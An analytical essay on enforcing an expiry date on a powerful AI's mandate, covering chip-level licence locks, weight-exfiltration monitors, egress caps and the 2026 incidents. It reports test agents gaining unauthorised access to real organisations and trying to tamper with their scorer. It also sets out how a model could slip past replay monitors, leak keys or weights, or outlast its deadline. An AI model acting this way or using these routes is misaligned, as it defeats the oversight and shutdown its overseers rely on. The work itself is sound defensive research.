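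1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real channels are not independent. Reviewers who misjudge how people respond to the system will misjudge every channel that ends with a person.

But an AI whose mandate gives it many channels need not have many channels into the expiry mechanism. A licence check can accept one short message in a fixed format, whether the AI runs a single laboratory or a whole country's hospitals. The reply about missing channels is therefore strong for the lock itself, but weak for the weights, hardware elsewhere and the key holders, because the mandate gives the system ways to reach all of them. The case for strong uncontainability is most plausible where human psychology is involved, as it is with the key holders.

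### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2026, AI developers and testers disclosed several cases in which agents exceeded the limits set for them. In July, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Seventeen of the actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI,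 Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation had found further cases.

These incidents support a modest form of the argument about unlisted routes. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it did not anticipate that they would use it against real people. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as capabilities advanced. But its staff understood what the agents had done once they read the records, so the case does not resemble the air conditioner example. The designers missed a route they could have listed, and more careful review can reduce that kind of error.

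None of the systems faced an expiry date, so the incidents are not direct evidence that a system would try to outlast one. The agents seem to have been pursuing their tasks. METR and Redwood examined the agents' written reasoning and found that their most common reason for joining the Hugging Face attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. AISI likewise concluded that its agents acted to complete their assigned task, which Schneier (2026) calls "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, went further in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, describing the Hugging Face system as one that "was directed to do something, and then did it". That understates what METR and Redwood later found, since fooling the scorer was not the task. But even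 a system that places no value on its own survival has a reason to continue past its deadline if it still has work to finish.

The test conditions also limit what can be concluded from these incidents. Anthropic's models were working in an environment accidentally connected to the internet, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests*. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox, the environment that separated the tests from the institute's other systems. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but in others agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. METR and Redwood did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so their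 findings do not show whether a better boundary would have held. One of the investigators nevertheless called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence.

AISI's agents began their unsanctioned activity on 25 July. The institute's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it writes that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

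## The view that a deadline holds against a bounded adversary and buys time

Engineers who design chip locks rarely claim that the locks would stop every attacker. They describe an attacker with a certain budget, skill set and kind of access, and try to make the lock cost more to defeat than that attacker can spend. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a flexHEG device is secure enough if circumventing it would cost most actors more than they would gain. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes locks in a chip's firmware, the low-level software built into the device, and says they are "not intended to achieve perfect security".

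An expiry mechanism of this kind would end a mandate on time if the attacker is below the stated level of capability, and would delay a stronger attacker. Its value depends on whether an AI system resembles the attacker the engineers planned for, and on how long their estimate of that attacker stays accurate.

### The attacker's budget

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most explicit budget for an attacker. Its main attacker is a covert non-governmental project with $1 billion and a lot of hardware expertise that wants to unlock chips in large numbers. The more ambitious version is a state that holds the chips and attacks them openly. The state may have helped design or manufacture the chips, and it may know of unpublished weaknesses in ciphers.

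The goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A covert project with a budget of $1 billion could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips, so the lock succeeds against it if unlocking costs more than that on average. Somebody might still unlock a single chip at great expense, but the lock isn't meant to prevent that.

Petrie and Aarne also distinguish between attackers who give up if they are likely to be caught and attackers who don't care. A company evading regulation belongs to the first group and can involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might talk. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering is enough against such a company. A state that openly breaks a treaty could put thousands of experts to work, and against that state the device has to disable itself before anyone gets inside.

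Ansari (2026) draws a similar conclusion for treaties in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Locks should make circumvention more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and attacks by states should leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in the monitoring of nuclear material.

Deterrence of this sort works poorly on a system whose mandate is about to end. Early in the mandate, the system has a reason to avoid detection, because its overseers could revoke the mandate. But the threat of losing its powers has little effect on a system that will lose them next week anyway. Finding evidence of tampering a month after the mandate lapses doesn't help either, if the system has kept its power in the meantime. The lock therefore has to prevent circumvention, which is harder than detecting it.

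### How the embedded off-switch works

Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, inside each AI chip. Every block checks licences independently of the others:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
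3. The block checks the signed licence that comes back against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

The last step makes the lock hard to remove. Each block performs a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing packets of data. Petrie calls this job essential logic. An attacker who cut out the blocks would also lose these functions.

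A block is very unlikely to repeat a nonce. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, used two licences per block every day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new nonce matched any earlier one would be about 10⁻²⁵.

A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator and the remaining logic are small, so Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

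Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block is enough once designers add protection against side channels and deliberate disturbance of the circuit. Side channels are a concern mainly for blocks that hold secret keys, and Petrie's main block holds only a public key. Protection against disturbance would still take space, but even if each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up about 5% of the chip, which is expensive but not prohibitive for machines built for an emergency.

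Petrie doesn't explain how the authoriser decides whether to issue a licence, and says only that this might be a domestic regulator or a group of countries with an agreement. That omission is reasonable in a paper about circuits, but a block accepts any correctly signed licence, even if the system deceived the key holders or a thief stole the key.

### Why redundancy helps the defender

In computer security, the defender usually has to close every hole, while the attacker needs to find only one. Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this, because an attacker who defeats one block still faces thousands more and must not damage the chip along the way. Suppose that a physical attack works on any given block 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it works on all 10,000 blocks of a chip is

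0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about one in 22,000.

This calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat every block, as Petrie states in the introduction. But in the description of the design, Petrie writes that the attacker has to disable "the majority". If a majority is enough, the same attack is almost certain to succeed. The number of blocks the attacker has to defeat depends on how well a chip computes when some of its blocks have stopped, and a neural network may tolerate a fair number of wrong results. Designers could measure this before manufacture by simulating a chip with some blocks off and checking whether it can still run a useful model.

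The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently, but a design mistake in a block appears in every copy, so one method might defeat all 10,000 at once. To address this, Petrie proposes putting several kinds of block on the same chip. Some would use different signature algorithms, including ones that should resist quantum computers. Others would replace the random number generator with a counter, or the public key with a secret key shared with the authoriser.

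One kind uses no cryptography. The manufacturer stores 10,000 secret bits in the block and gives the authoriser a copy, and each licence must contain the 50 bits that the nonce selects. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years. By then an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would need about 2^25 guesses to forge a licence. If the block accepts one guess a second, those guesses would take about a year.

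A year is much longer than a six-week mandate, though far shorter than the billions of years it would take to guess a 128-bit key, and the figure doesn't depend on an unproved assumption about ciphers. In six weeks an attacker could make about 3.6 million guesses at a block, which gives a roughly 11% chance of success, and the attacker would have to succeed at a large share of the blocks.

Mixing designs helps only if the chip needs working blocks of every design. If 90% of the blocks share one design and the chip can run without the rest, a flaw in that design is enough to unlock the chip. The layout should therefore make the chip useless whenever all the blocks of any one design have stopped.

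### Firmware licences and the sealed enclosure

An earlier proposal works on existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware update that makes a chip halt when its licence runs out. The licence specifies the chip, a serial number and a number of clock cycles, the steps in which a processor works. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The chip accepts only serial numbers higher than the last one it used, so a licence can't be reused.

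An advantage of setting a deadline in cycles rather than operations is that a program gains less by working slowly, because cycles pass even when a running chip does little useful work.

The lock needs a chip that rejects firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed, blocks a return to older firmware, and has memory that outsiders can't easily rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features. Petrie estimated that a trial version of the lock would take about three months to develop, and that existing chips could have the lock within a year.

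But the firmware checks the licence in one place, so an attacker needs to defeat only one check. A chip that never installs a fix can also run flawed software indefinitely. The authoriser could reduce that risk by refusing to license any chip that doesn't attest to running the latest version. It would also need to confirm that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more, since this design would otherwise allow stockpiling.

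FlexHEG protects a single guarantee processor with a sealed enclosure instead of spreading the check across the chip. Ansari points out that this lets engineers concentrate on defending one boundary, but makes that boundary a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne judge that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures. They also judge that the cost per device of doing so is hard to estimate, yet a design that relies on being too expensive to defeat needs that estimate.

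Repairs make it harder to keep the enclosure closed. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. At that rate, a six-week mandate on as many chips would have about 360 interruptions. If technicians replace parts throughout, they will have regular physical access to the machines, and they might be following the AI's own instructions. Sealing spare chips inside from the start would reduce the need to open the enclosure.

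| | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switch | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the check happens | Software in existing chips | Thousands of circuits inside a new chip | A separate processor sealed in with the chip |
| Proponents' estimate of the time needed | Up to a year | 1–4 years to change chip designs | 2–4 years if it fits existing hardware easily |
| Main physical weakness | A single check | A flaw that all blocks share | A single enclosure |
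| Software that a program could attack | The chip's firmware | Very little | The guarantee processor's firmware |
| Correcting a flaw after delivery | Update | New chips | Update |

None of the stronger designs is close to ready. In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and classed both embedded off-switches and flexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. Ansari rated licensing that builds on the attestation features of commercial chips as "near-term", and an arrangement in which several parties must sign before a training run can start as "speculative". The ratings rest on published work, so they would miss a secret prototype. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

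Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development. The makers of an emergency system wouldn't have to wait that long, because they need locks only on their own machines. Everyone else's chips would remain unlocked, however. If the makers had to act next year, a firmware licence would probably be the only one of the three options available.

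### When the attacker is the program on the chip

These proposals assume a human attacker, usually the chip's owner. Physical attacks are harder for an AI running on the chip than for a person, and software attacks are easier.

Editing a circuit, measuring signals inside a chip and opening a sealed enclosure all require a laboratory, so the AI would need accomplices. To unlock 10,000 chips during a six-week mandate, they would have to process about ten an hour around the clock. They would also have to take the chips out of service, which anyone watching the building should notice. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for states to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. So as long as the AI has no robots or laboratories of its own, the physical defences should hold better against it than against the states the designers worry about.

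Flaws in firmware are a greater danger. The AI's own software already runs on the machines, so it doesn't need to break in to look for flaws. It may also be able to exploit one flaw on every chip at once without leaving a mark on any enclosure. The embedded blocks are less vulnerable to this because they are fixed circuits with almost no software to exploit.

The AI can also influence what the chip computes. Petrie warns that a workload might use only the parts of a chip that no block controls, and recommends auditing the layout so that several blocks control each path. Rewriting a large workload to avoid the blocks would be laborious for a human owner, but an AI that writes its own software might manage it. Formal verification suits this problem well because whether any path avoids the blocks depends only on a fixed circuit.

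A budget of $1 billion describes such an attacker poorly, because the AI spends other people's money and its labour consists of copies of itself working on chips it already has. A more useful threat model would state how many copies can run, how much of their work nobody reviews, what the AI can buy and whom it can instruct. The AI's makers set most of these limits when they write its mandate. For example, they can keep chip maintenance outside its authority and forbid it to buy laboratory equipment, whereas they can't reduce a foreign state's budget.

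The deadline also limits how long an attack from inside can last. When the chips halt, the program on them halts too, so the attack must succeed before then. Afterwards, only accomplices or a copy elsewhere can continue it, and the lock needs to hold only until staff have cut the power and removed the chips. A bounded lock buys time in this sense, and holding that long is much easier than holding forever. Cutting the power at the deadline helps even if somebody has tampered with the count, because every block in Petrie's design restarts with an allowance of zero.

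Large numbers of chips and blocks may not protect against data theft. Petrie and Aarne note that avoiding licences might require modifying thousands of chips or more, whereas stealing sensitive data might require compromising only one. The licence procedure also sends data out of the building, about 10 kilobytes of nonces by Petrie's estimate, which Petrie acknowledges could worry the operators of isolated data centres.

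### How quickly attackers improve

A bound that engineers set against today's attackers becomes less reliable as attackers improve. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks one part of this improvement by estimating how long human experts would need for the cyber tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time. For example, it put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

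The institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write, so its results understate what the models can do. Without the limit, they succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time. But only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate series by Lyptus Research, which shows a somewhat slower trend but also an acceleration.

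The newest evidence comes from a harder test. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the protected part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. These sums are far smaller than the budgets in hardware threat models, though a company network is a very different target from a lock in a chip.

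The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, one important protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. The result applies most directly to the ordinary computers around an expiry mechanism's lock, such as the servers that receive licence requests. The authoriser shouldn't assume that a well-run office network will protect these computers.

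The test also shows how hard it is to predict how long a barrier will last. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that Britain's AI minister said the test had been expected to remain unsolved until the following year.

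### What a five-year lock would face

A lock in silicon stays as it is for the life of the chip. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every *d* months, it grows over five years by a factor of 2^(60/*d*):

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | Lyptus Research, since 2019 | About 70 times |
| 8 months | AISI, estimate of November 2025 | About 180 times |
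| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, since 2024 | About 1,500 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, estimate of February 2026 | About 7,000 times |

The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed it reliably. Growth by a factor of 7,000 would turn 12 hours into 84,000, or about 42 years of full-time work. AISI stresses that its curve is not a prediction, and nobody knows whether the trend will continue for five years or whether it applies to chip locks. Designers can still compare the figure with their threat model. A state that assigned 1,000 experts to a lock for a year would put in 1,000 person-years of work, so a lock that withstood it would still have some margin after five years. However, an AI could run many copies at once, and nobody has tested a lock this way.

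Not every part of the lock would weaken at the same rate. If attackers' guessing speed doubled 13 times, a 128-bit key would be as hard to guess as a 115-bit key is today, still far out of reach. Better hacking skills don't make the laboratory work on 10,000 chips much faster. The trend mainly increases the risk from mistakes the designers overlooked, because an attacker who can do 42 years of expert work may find a flaw that reviewers missed in six months of review. This is a reason to put only very simple circuits into silicon and keep anything complicated where engineers can correct it.

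The delay that matters runs from the day the engineers fix the design to the end of the mandate. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the increase is about sixfold over one year and about 1,200-fold over four. Makers who expect to need a mandate should therefore use the newest locked chips they can get, and set a date after which they will no longer trust each generation. If a flaw lets an old generation run without a licence, refusing licences would not be enough, and the makers would have to physically remove the chips.

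Designers should also have the strongest AI models available attack the design before they grant the mandate. AISI notes that frontier models can strengthen defenders as well as attackers. If the models find no flaw, designers learn roughly how much effort the lock can withstand. But the system that receives the mandate may be more capable than any model used in the test, and designers would have to guess how much margin to leave for the difference. They also wouldn't keep a lead over other attackers for long. In July 2026 AISI estimated that models whose weights anyone can download trail the best closed models in cyber skills by only four to seven months.

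## Can the weights be kept from leaving before the deadline?

The most direct way around a chip lock is to copy the weights out before the deadline and run them on suitable unlocked hardware. An expiry date on the system's authority is less vulnerable to copying, because a copy also has no valid credentials after the deadline.

### A working system has to send something out

An AI with a mandate to order supplies or instruct laboratories needs an outgoing connection. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, point out that an inference server, the computer that runs a model for its users, has to return text to them. The server's owner can monitor and slow this channel but can't close it.

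The defender's main advantage is the size of the weights. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1 TB, far more than most secrets stolen over networks. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) proposed capping outgoing data so tightly that an attacker couldn't get the weights out even with complete control of the inference servers. Companies already use such caps. In May 2025 Anthropic listed limits on outgoing bandwidth among its protections for weights, along with two-party authorisation, but it designed those protections against non-state attackers.

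A mandate may give the system authority over the site's own network, so the cap has to be enforced by a device that the mandate doesn't cover, ideally a link that physically can't carry more data than the cap allows. The cap also has to apply to the site as a whole rather than to each server. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, which could finish before anyone had time to intervene.

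A cap achieves little by itself at commercial volumes. If a site sends out 1,000 GB of text a day, an attacker who took over the whole channel could send out a 1 TB model in one day. Rinberg and colleagues try to reduce the share of the channel that an attacker can use without being caught.

### Replaying the output on a trusted server

They define the problem as a game between an attacker who controls the inference server and a "warden" who inspects what leaves it:

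1. The attacker and an outside accomplice agree on a plan in advance.
2. The game gives the attacker *n* random bits, which stand for the weights.
3. The attacker sends a message that is supposed to be one of the model's answers.
4. If the warden flags the message, the attacker loses.
5. Otherwise the accomplice tries to work out the *n* bits from the message. The attacker wins if every bit is right.

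Suppose that the warden would accept *S* different messages in reply to a given prompt. The accomplice can draw at most *S* different conclusions, so the chance of winning is at most *S*/2^*n*. A blind guess already succeeds with probability 1/2^*n*, which leaves the attacker an advantage of at most

(*S* − 1)/2^*n*.

A message can carry at most log₂ *S* bits of stolen data, however clever the attacker is, so the defender needs to make *S* as small as possible.

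Replaying the model's answers does this. The server computes each answer from the prompt, the weights and a seed, a number that determines every random choice. A trusted verification server can therefore repeat the computation for a random sample of answers and check that each token matches. If computers repeated the arithmetic exactly, only one answer to each prompt would pass with a given seed, and nothing could leak this way. In practice, small rounding differences between runs sometimes change a token. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden can use only this variation.

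The check takes fairly little compute. A server can process every position of a finished answer at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing the answer. It also needs to check only a sample of messages. If 1% of all messages carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one that does.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic without being detected, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200. They calculate that stealing a 1 TB model from a site that sends 1,000 GB a day would take over 200 days, compared with about one day without the check.

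That calculation applies a result from a 30-billion-parameter model to one perhaps 30 times as large. The experiments also used prompts from ordinary conversations, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much more an attacker could leak by choosing the prompts. An AI that works as an agent writes many of its own prompts, so designers should add a safety margin to the 0.5% estimate.

The method also requires that the verification server is honest, that the logs are complete and safe from alteration, and that the attacker can neither predict which answers the server will check nor influence the seeds. It assumes no side channels and that nobody has physical access. A mandate should therefore give the system no authority over logging, sampling or the verification server. That server holds a second copy of the weights, but it only has to send out verdicts, so its own egress cap can be extremely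 tight.

### When the model itself is the attacker

Rinberg and colleagues say in a footnote that their scheme does not defend against a model that reveals its own weights as "intended behavior". Replay checks whether the model really wrote a text, so any text it did write passes, whatever it contains.

That exception is minor for a company worried about hackers. It matters more here because the attacker is the model, and anything it chooses to write is genuine output. Replay still helps if the system breaks into its own inference server and tampers with the answers there, but not if it can obtain the weights as data and send them out as part of its ordinary work.

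A running model normally can't read its own weights without a tool or program that has access to the memory or files holding them. The fix is to deny that access to every tool the system can use, and to use the machines that load the weights for nothing else. If this separation fails, the 0.5% figure no longer applies, and the cap is the only remaining limit.

Replay also checks only the text that the model generates. An agent with a mandate will send out other data too, such as laboratory measurements and program results. Designers should assume that an attacker could use all of this other data to smuggle out weights, and give it a separate, much lower cap.

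### What a newer detector catches and misses

Rinberg and colleagues' rule is applied to each token separately, and they don't specify how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. Their figure for the share of honest tokens wrongly flagged is below 0.01 in one place and 0.01% in another. At about four bytes per token, 1,000 GB a day is 250 billion tokens, so even the lower rate would produce 25 million false flags a day if the server checked every token.

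Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address this by combining evidence from many answers. Their monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and grows when answers differ from the replay more often, or by a wider margin, than honest answers do. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. The chance of a false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts, model and hardware are the same as during calibration.

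In tests on four models, with 1,000 resampled sequences of 250 answers for each setting, the monitor caught an attacker who didn't know the seed in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no alarm on honest traffic. The older rule, adapted to raise an alarm at the first token it classes as dangerous, missed the same attacker entirely and raised an alarm in nearly every honest sequence.

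An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token in every sequence, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. Honest answers from that model differ more from their replays, which makes a leak harder to detect.

A leak of 0.030 bits per token uses about 0.1% of the traffic, so at 1,000 GB a day, 1 TB would take almost three years to leave. But a 256-bit key could leave in only about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of the average length in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that leaks this slow may delay the theft of full weights for long enough, but that their monitor doesn't stop small secrets from leaving.

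The tests don't show whether a slow leak of the full weights would go undetected. They stopped at 250 answers, but leaking 1 TB at this rate would take almost a trillion answers. The researchers also had only 125 honest answers per model to calibrate the monitor, so they set its limits cautiously. More data would allow tighter limits.

Designers can also make the attack harder. If a separate, isolated component holds the seed and picks the tokens, breaking into the inference server doesn't reveal the seed. Reducing numerical noise would also leave the attacker less room to hide data in the output. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed to a model that OpenAI hosts, and found that about 95% of points in the text had only one continuation. For a Llama model on machines they controlled, the figure was 99.8%. Designers of an emergency system could aim for the second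 figure by running it on dedicated machines.

Calibration is harder in an emergency. It requires a period when the operators know nothing is leaking and the prompts resemble those the system will receive later. The makers could calibrate before they give the system any outside connection, but its work may change every week, and the system may influence which prompts it receives. They would have to recalibrate during the mandate, when they would have less reason to trust that nothing was leaking.

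### How tight the cap has to be

Let *M* be the size of the weights, *c* the factor by which a thief can compress them, *E* the amount of data that may leave each day, and *f* the share of it that an attacker can use. The weights take

*T* = *M* / (*c* × *f* × *E*)

days to leave. For 1,000 GB of uncompressed weights, a cap of 1,000 GB a day and a leakage of 0.5%, *T* is 200 days. That is longer than a six-week mandate but shorter than a one-year mandate. A five-year mandate lasts 1,826 days, so the cap would have to be below

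1,000 / (0.005 × 1,826) ≈ 110 GB a day.

Compression lowers the cap further. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue that a thief can accept much heavier compression than a company would, because the thief can retrain the model afterwards. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After retraining, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original.

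They call this 16-fold compression. Many companies already run models at 8 bits per parameter, and compressing from there would give a factor of about 7. A 7-billion-parameter model degraded more, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per parameter, but the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much data. They also suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model, but they based that figure on how closely the compressed weights match the originals and did not run the compressed model to see whether it still worked. Designers can reasonably plan for factors of 7 to 16, though larger models may compress better.

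The table gives the highest daily cap, in GB, that would prevent a 1 TB model from being fully copied out by the end of the mandate. The last column applies if replay fails or doesn't cover the traffic.

| Length of mandate | 0.5% leakage, no compression | 0.5% leakage, 7-fold compression | 0.5% leakage, 16-fold compression | All traffic usable, no compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4,800 | 680 | 300 | 24 |
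| One year | 550 | 78 | 34 | 2.7 |
| Five years | 110 | 16 | 6.8 | 0.55 |

Longer mandates need tighter caps on outgoing data because leaked weights accumulate. If 0.5% of the data the site sends out is leaked weights, 1 TB of weights will have left after 200 TB of traffic, or after 12.5 TB with 16-fold compression, however long that takes. Extending the mandate doesn't reset the total. If the makers set the cap for one year and the key holders renew the mandate four times, the weights could be outside early in the second year. A meter that counts all outgoing data from the day the system first runs, including during testing, would enforce the limit better than a daily cap alone.

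These figures are for an attacker that wants to stay hidden. Shortly before the deadline, it may no longer care about detection and could use the entire channel until someone stops it. Under the six-week cap of 300 GB a day, it could send out weights with 16-fold compression in five hours. If an operator took three days to notice, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July, the cap would have to be about 21 GB a day to prevent this. The staff's response time may therefore determine the cap for short mandates, while the slow leak determines it for a five-year mandate.

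A burst would at least be conspicuous, since it would crowd out the system's real work. The operators could also prevent it by holding every message until the verification server approves it, an option Rinberg and colleagues mention. This would delay all of the system's communications, and the server would have to check every message instead of a sample.

Even the tightest of these caps, 6.8 GB a day, allows more than a billion words at six bytes each, which is ample for orders and reports. Medical images, genetic sequences and engineering files could quickly exceed it. The makers should estimate this traffic before they set the length of the mandate, and keep the system near the people and equipment that need its largest files so that those files needn't leave the site.

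### Copies that never cross the network

A portable drive can hold 1 TB, and neither replay nor an egress cap stops an accomplice or a technician from carrying one out of the building. Someone the system has no authority over therefore has to account for every storage device that leaves.

Other copies of the weights may exist before the mandate begins, on development machines, in training clusters and in backups. Rinberg and colleagues warn about encrypted backups in particular, because whoever has the backup needs only a small key to open it, so the size of the weights no longer protects them.

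*Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, gives an idea of how much work the other routes involve. RAND proposes 262 security controls against 31 highly feasible ways of attacking weights, and expects organisations to need 6 to 12 months to put them in place. Makers who wait for an emergency before starting would be too late. The controls address organised crime and insiders, so they are a minimum for a system more capable than its designers.

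Before granting a mandate, the makers should list every copy of the weights and delete those they don't need. For the remaining copies, they can keep the keys in hardware that never releases them and require two people to approve any restoration from backup. (Whether the weights can also be encrypted so that they expire is a separate question.)

### What else could carry power past the deadline

The system could keep some of its power without getting its full weights out, by creating a smaller successor outside. One way to do this is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), OpenAI suspended users affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba over suspected distillation. The article also describes speculation that another Chinese company, Moonshot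 AI, used American companies' intellectual property to train its model Kimi K3. These suspicions show that AI companies treat ordinary answers as useful training material for a rival, though they don't establish how much of a model's ability distillation can transfer.

Replay can't detect distillation, because the outputs are genuine. Rinberg and colleagues say that distillation requires an entirely different set of defences, and suggest limiting how much any one user may request. A successor trained inside the site is also much easier to smuggle out than the original. With 30 billion parameters at 8 bits each, it would take up 30 GB, and at the 5 GB a day leaked in the 200-day example, it would be out in six days.

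A smaller model would probably be less capable, but it could still be useful to the system. The system might not even have to send one out, since an accomplice could download an open model. It would then only have to send what that model lacks, such as plans or training material. The most direct fix is to exclude training other models from the mandate and require separate human approval for any exception. Reviewers would also have to look for large sets of answers that serve no purpose in the emergency.

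Instructions are even smaller. A 100,000-word plan takes up about 0.6 MB, so any cap on outgoing data that allowed useful work would also let the plan out. The plan could direct staff, contractors or other AI systems long after the chips have stopped. The safeguard therefore has to apply to the people and machines that receive the instructions. Every order could have an end date no later than the mandate's, and a human successor could review all continuing contracts, payments and automated jobs when the mandate lapses.

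Credentials are the hardest to contain by limiting outbound data, since a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long. Given Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' results, designers should assume that any secret the system can read may already have leaked. Rinberg and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials, which stop working even if nobody discovers the theft. At expiry, the operators should also replace every password and key that the system could have read, including those it created itself. The secret that signs licences should never be on a machine that the system can reach, because replacing it at expiry could be too late.

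## Is there unlocked hardware to run on afterwards?

A copy of the weights that has left the site is inert until somebody loads it onto chips that run without a licence. The chance that a copy is running after the lapse is therefore

P(weights leave) × P(the copy finds suitable unlocked hardware, if they leave).

A deadline holds only if at least one of these factors is small. If unlocked chips are plentiful, the second factor is close to one, and the deadline depends entirely on preventing a leak of the weights. A leak matters much less if locks cover nearly every capable chip.

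### What one copy needs

The trillion-parameter model from the egress-cap calculations takes up 1 TB at 8 bits per parameter. An accelerator, a chip designed for AI computing, often has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need

1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 12.5, or 13 accelerators.

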